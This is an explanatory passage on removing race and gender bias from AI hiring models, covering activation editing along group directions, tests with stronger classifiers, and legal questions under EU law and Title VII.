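A stricter version gives the adversary the numbers inside the scoring model instead of just the final score. The model then has to discard anything that reveals an applicant's group, including information that may be relevant to the job. If most applicants with forklift licences are men, for example, a model for warehouse jobs might learn to ignore the licence. Redacting words from CVs can also remove information relevant to the job.

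As with redacted CVs, a stronger classifier might still find information that the adversary missed.

### Editing a language model

Retraining a large language model is expensive, but a developer can instead edit how it processes an application. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it updates in a series of layers. Gender often corresponds to a *direction*, a weighted combination of these numbers that tends to be higher for one gender than the other.

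Karvonen and Marks used such directions to reduce the gaps in interview rates that appeared when they gave models realistic hiring prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one group's averages from the other's to find the direction.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
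4. Whenever the model reads an application, move its position along the direction to the midpoint, and leave everything else unchanged.

For example, if women's CVs average 10 on the gender direction and men's average 4, the edit sets every CV to the midpoint, 7. This includes a CV that would have measured 11 because of the name Maria and one that would have measured 3 because of the name Mark. The edit applies to every word and every layer.

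They tested the edit on four openly available models from Google and Mistral, using real CVs from IT workers. Before the edit, one model, Mistral Small, favoured Black candidates by 11 percentage points when given a realistic prompt, despite instructions not to discriminate. After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and never above 2.5 in any model or prompt. The edit also worked when the only sign of a candidate's race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the invented scenarios hadn't used colleges as a clue. This suggests that the edit removed something more general than a reaction to names.

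The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by no more than 1.8 points. A cruder edit, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The experiment covered only Black and White men and women, and most prompts had no detailed job description. It is still the best evidence so far that editing a model's internals can work where instructions fail, because the same edit worked across several prompts.

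Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used university admissions decisions to find where two smaller models represent race, then edited those representations when the models made hiring decisions. The edit reduced bias by 63% in a Gemma model but didn't meaningfully help in Llama 3.2. They concluded that models represent race differently for different tasks. An employer would therefore have to test an edit on its own vacancies before relying on it.

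An edit that covers race and gender may also miss another characteristic. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that the models it tested favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled candidates. The later stage of training that teaches models to follow instructions and behave acceptably had shifted their internal representations in those directions, so a new version of a model could need a new edit.

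A model may need editing even if it hires from different groups at equal rates. In the hiring experiment in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups, but an internal signal that influenced the models' decisions did. A different prompt might turn that difference into unequal decisions, as adding realistic details to the prompt did in Karvonen and Marks's study.

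These methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which many employers don't have, including those that use Claude, GPT or Gemini models through an online service. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) points out that these employers have few options besides changing the prompt. They can also redact the applications or ask the provider to edit the model's internal numbers.

### What a stronger classifier can recover

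Moving everyone to the midpoint of one direction doesn't remove all information about gender. Suppose two of the model's internal numbers are each either 1 or −1, and are equal for women and opposite for men. If each combination is equally common within its group, both numbers average zero in both groups, so there is no difference in averages to remove. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted numbers, couldn't predict gender from these two, but a classifier that checked whether they were equal would identify everyone's gender correctly.

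Researchers therefore test newer methods with more flexible classifiers. *MUtE* (2026), for example, uses small neural networks to check whether gender remains in a model's representations of short biographies.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows how badly a simpler edit can perform on such a test. The researchers edited the internal numbers of Llama-2-7B to switch the gender it expressed, then trained new classifiers to recover the original gender:

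| Edit | Accuracy in recovering the original gender | Accuracy in identifying profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Three earlier methods | 89.1–99.3% | 54.4–56.2% |
| New method | 63.3% | 49.5% |

In most cases, all the earlier methods changed which gender the model expressed, but they made the original gender easier to recover, probably because the edit left a trace that differed between women and men. The new method removed much more information about gender, but also some about profession, which a recruiter would want to keep.

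These edits tried to switch gender, whereas Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise it, so the figures don't measure how much gender information their method leaves behind. An employer doesn't need to remove every trace of gender if what remains has no effect on decisions. The best check is to repeat the name-swap experiment after the edit, using the employer's own prompts, and compare selection rates among real applicants.

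### Legal questions about using group data in training

Training on real applicants' ethnicity requires a legal basis for using special category data. In the EU, Article 4a may provide one, since it covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, but anyone relying on it must meet its safeguards. Karvonen and Marks's method largely avoids this problem because its directions come from invented scenarios, which contain no personal data.

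Kilbertus and colleagues argue that a model avoids disparate treatment under discrimination law if it doesn't take the characteristic as an input, because people with identical applications then get the same score. A rejected applicant from group A could object that the developer chose the model's weights because of how they affect each group. For example, the model might narrow the gap between the groups by giving extra points for a proxy, such as a language that many members of group B speak.

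The law is least certain for US employers. Title VII prohibits them from adjusting test scores or using different pass marks on the basis of race or sex. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court distinguished designing a fair test from discarding its results, so fairness-constrained training is easier to defend if it happens before anyone applies than if it changes the results of people already scored. It is unclear how far courts would extend that distinction to a model trained to bring racial groups' selection rates closer together.

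An edit that stops a model from reacting to names is probably safer, because it aims to make the model ignore race rather than to produce a particular result for each group. But it wouldn't narrow a gap caused by a requirement such as ten years of unbroken employment.
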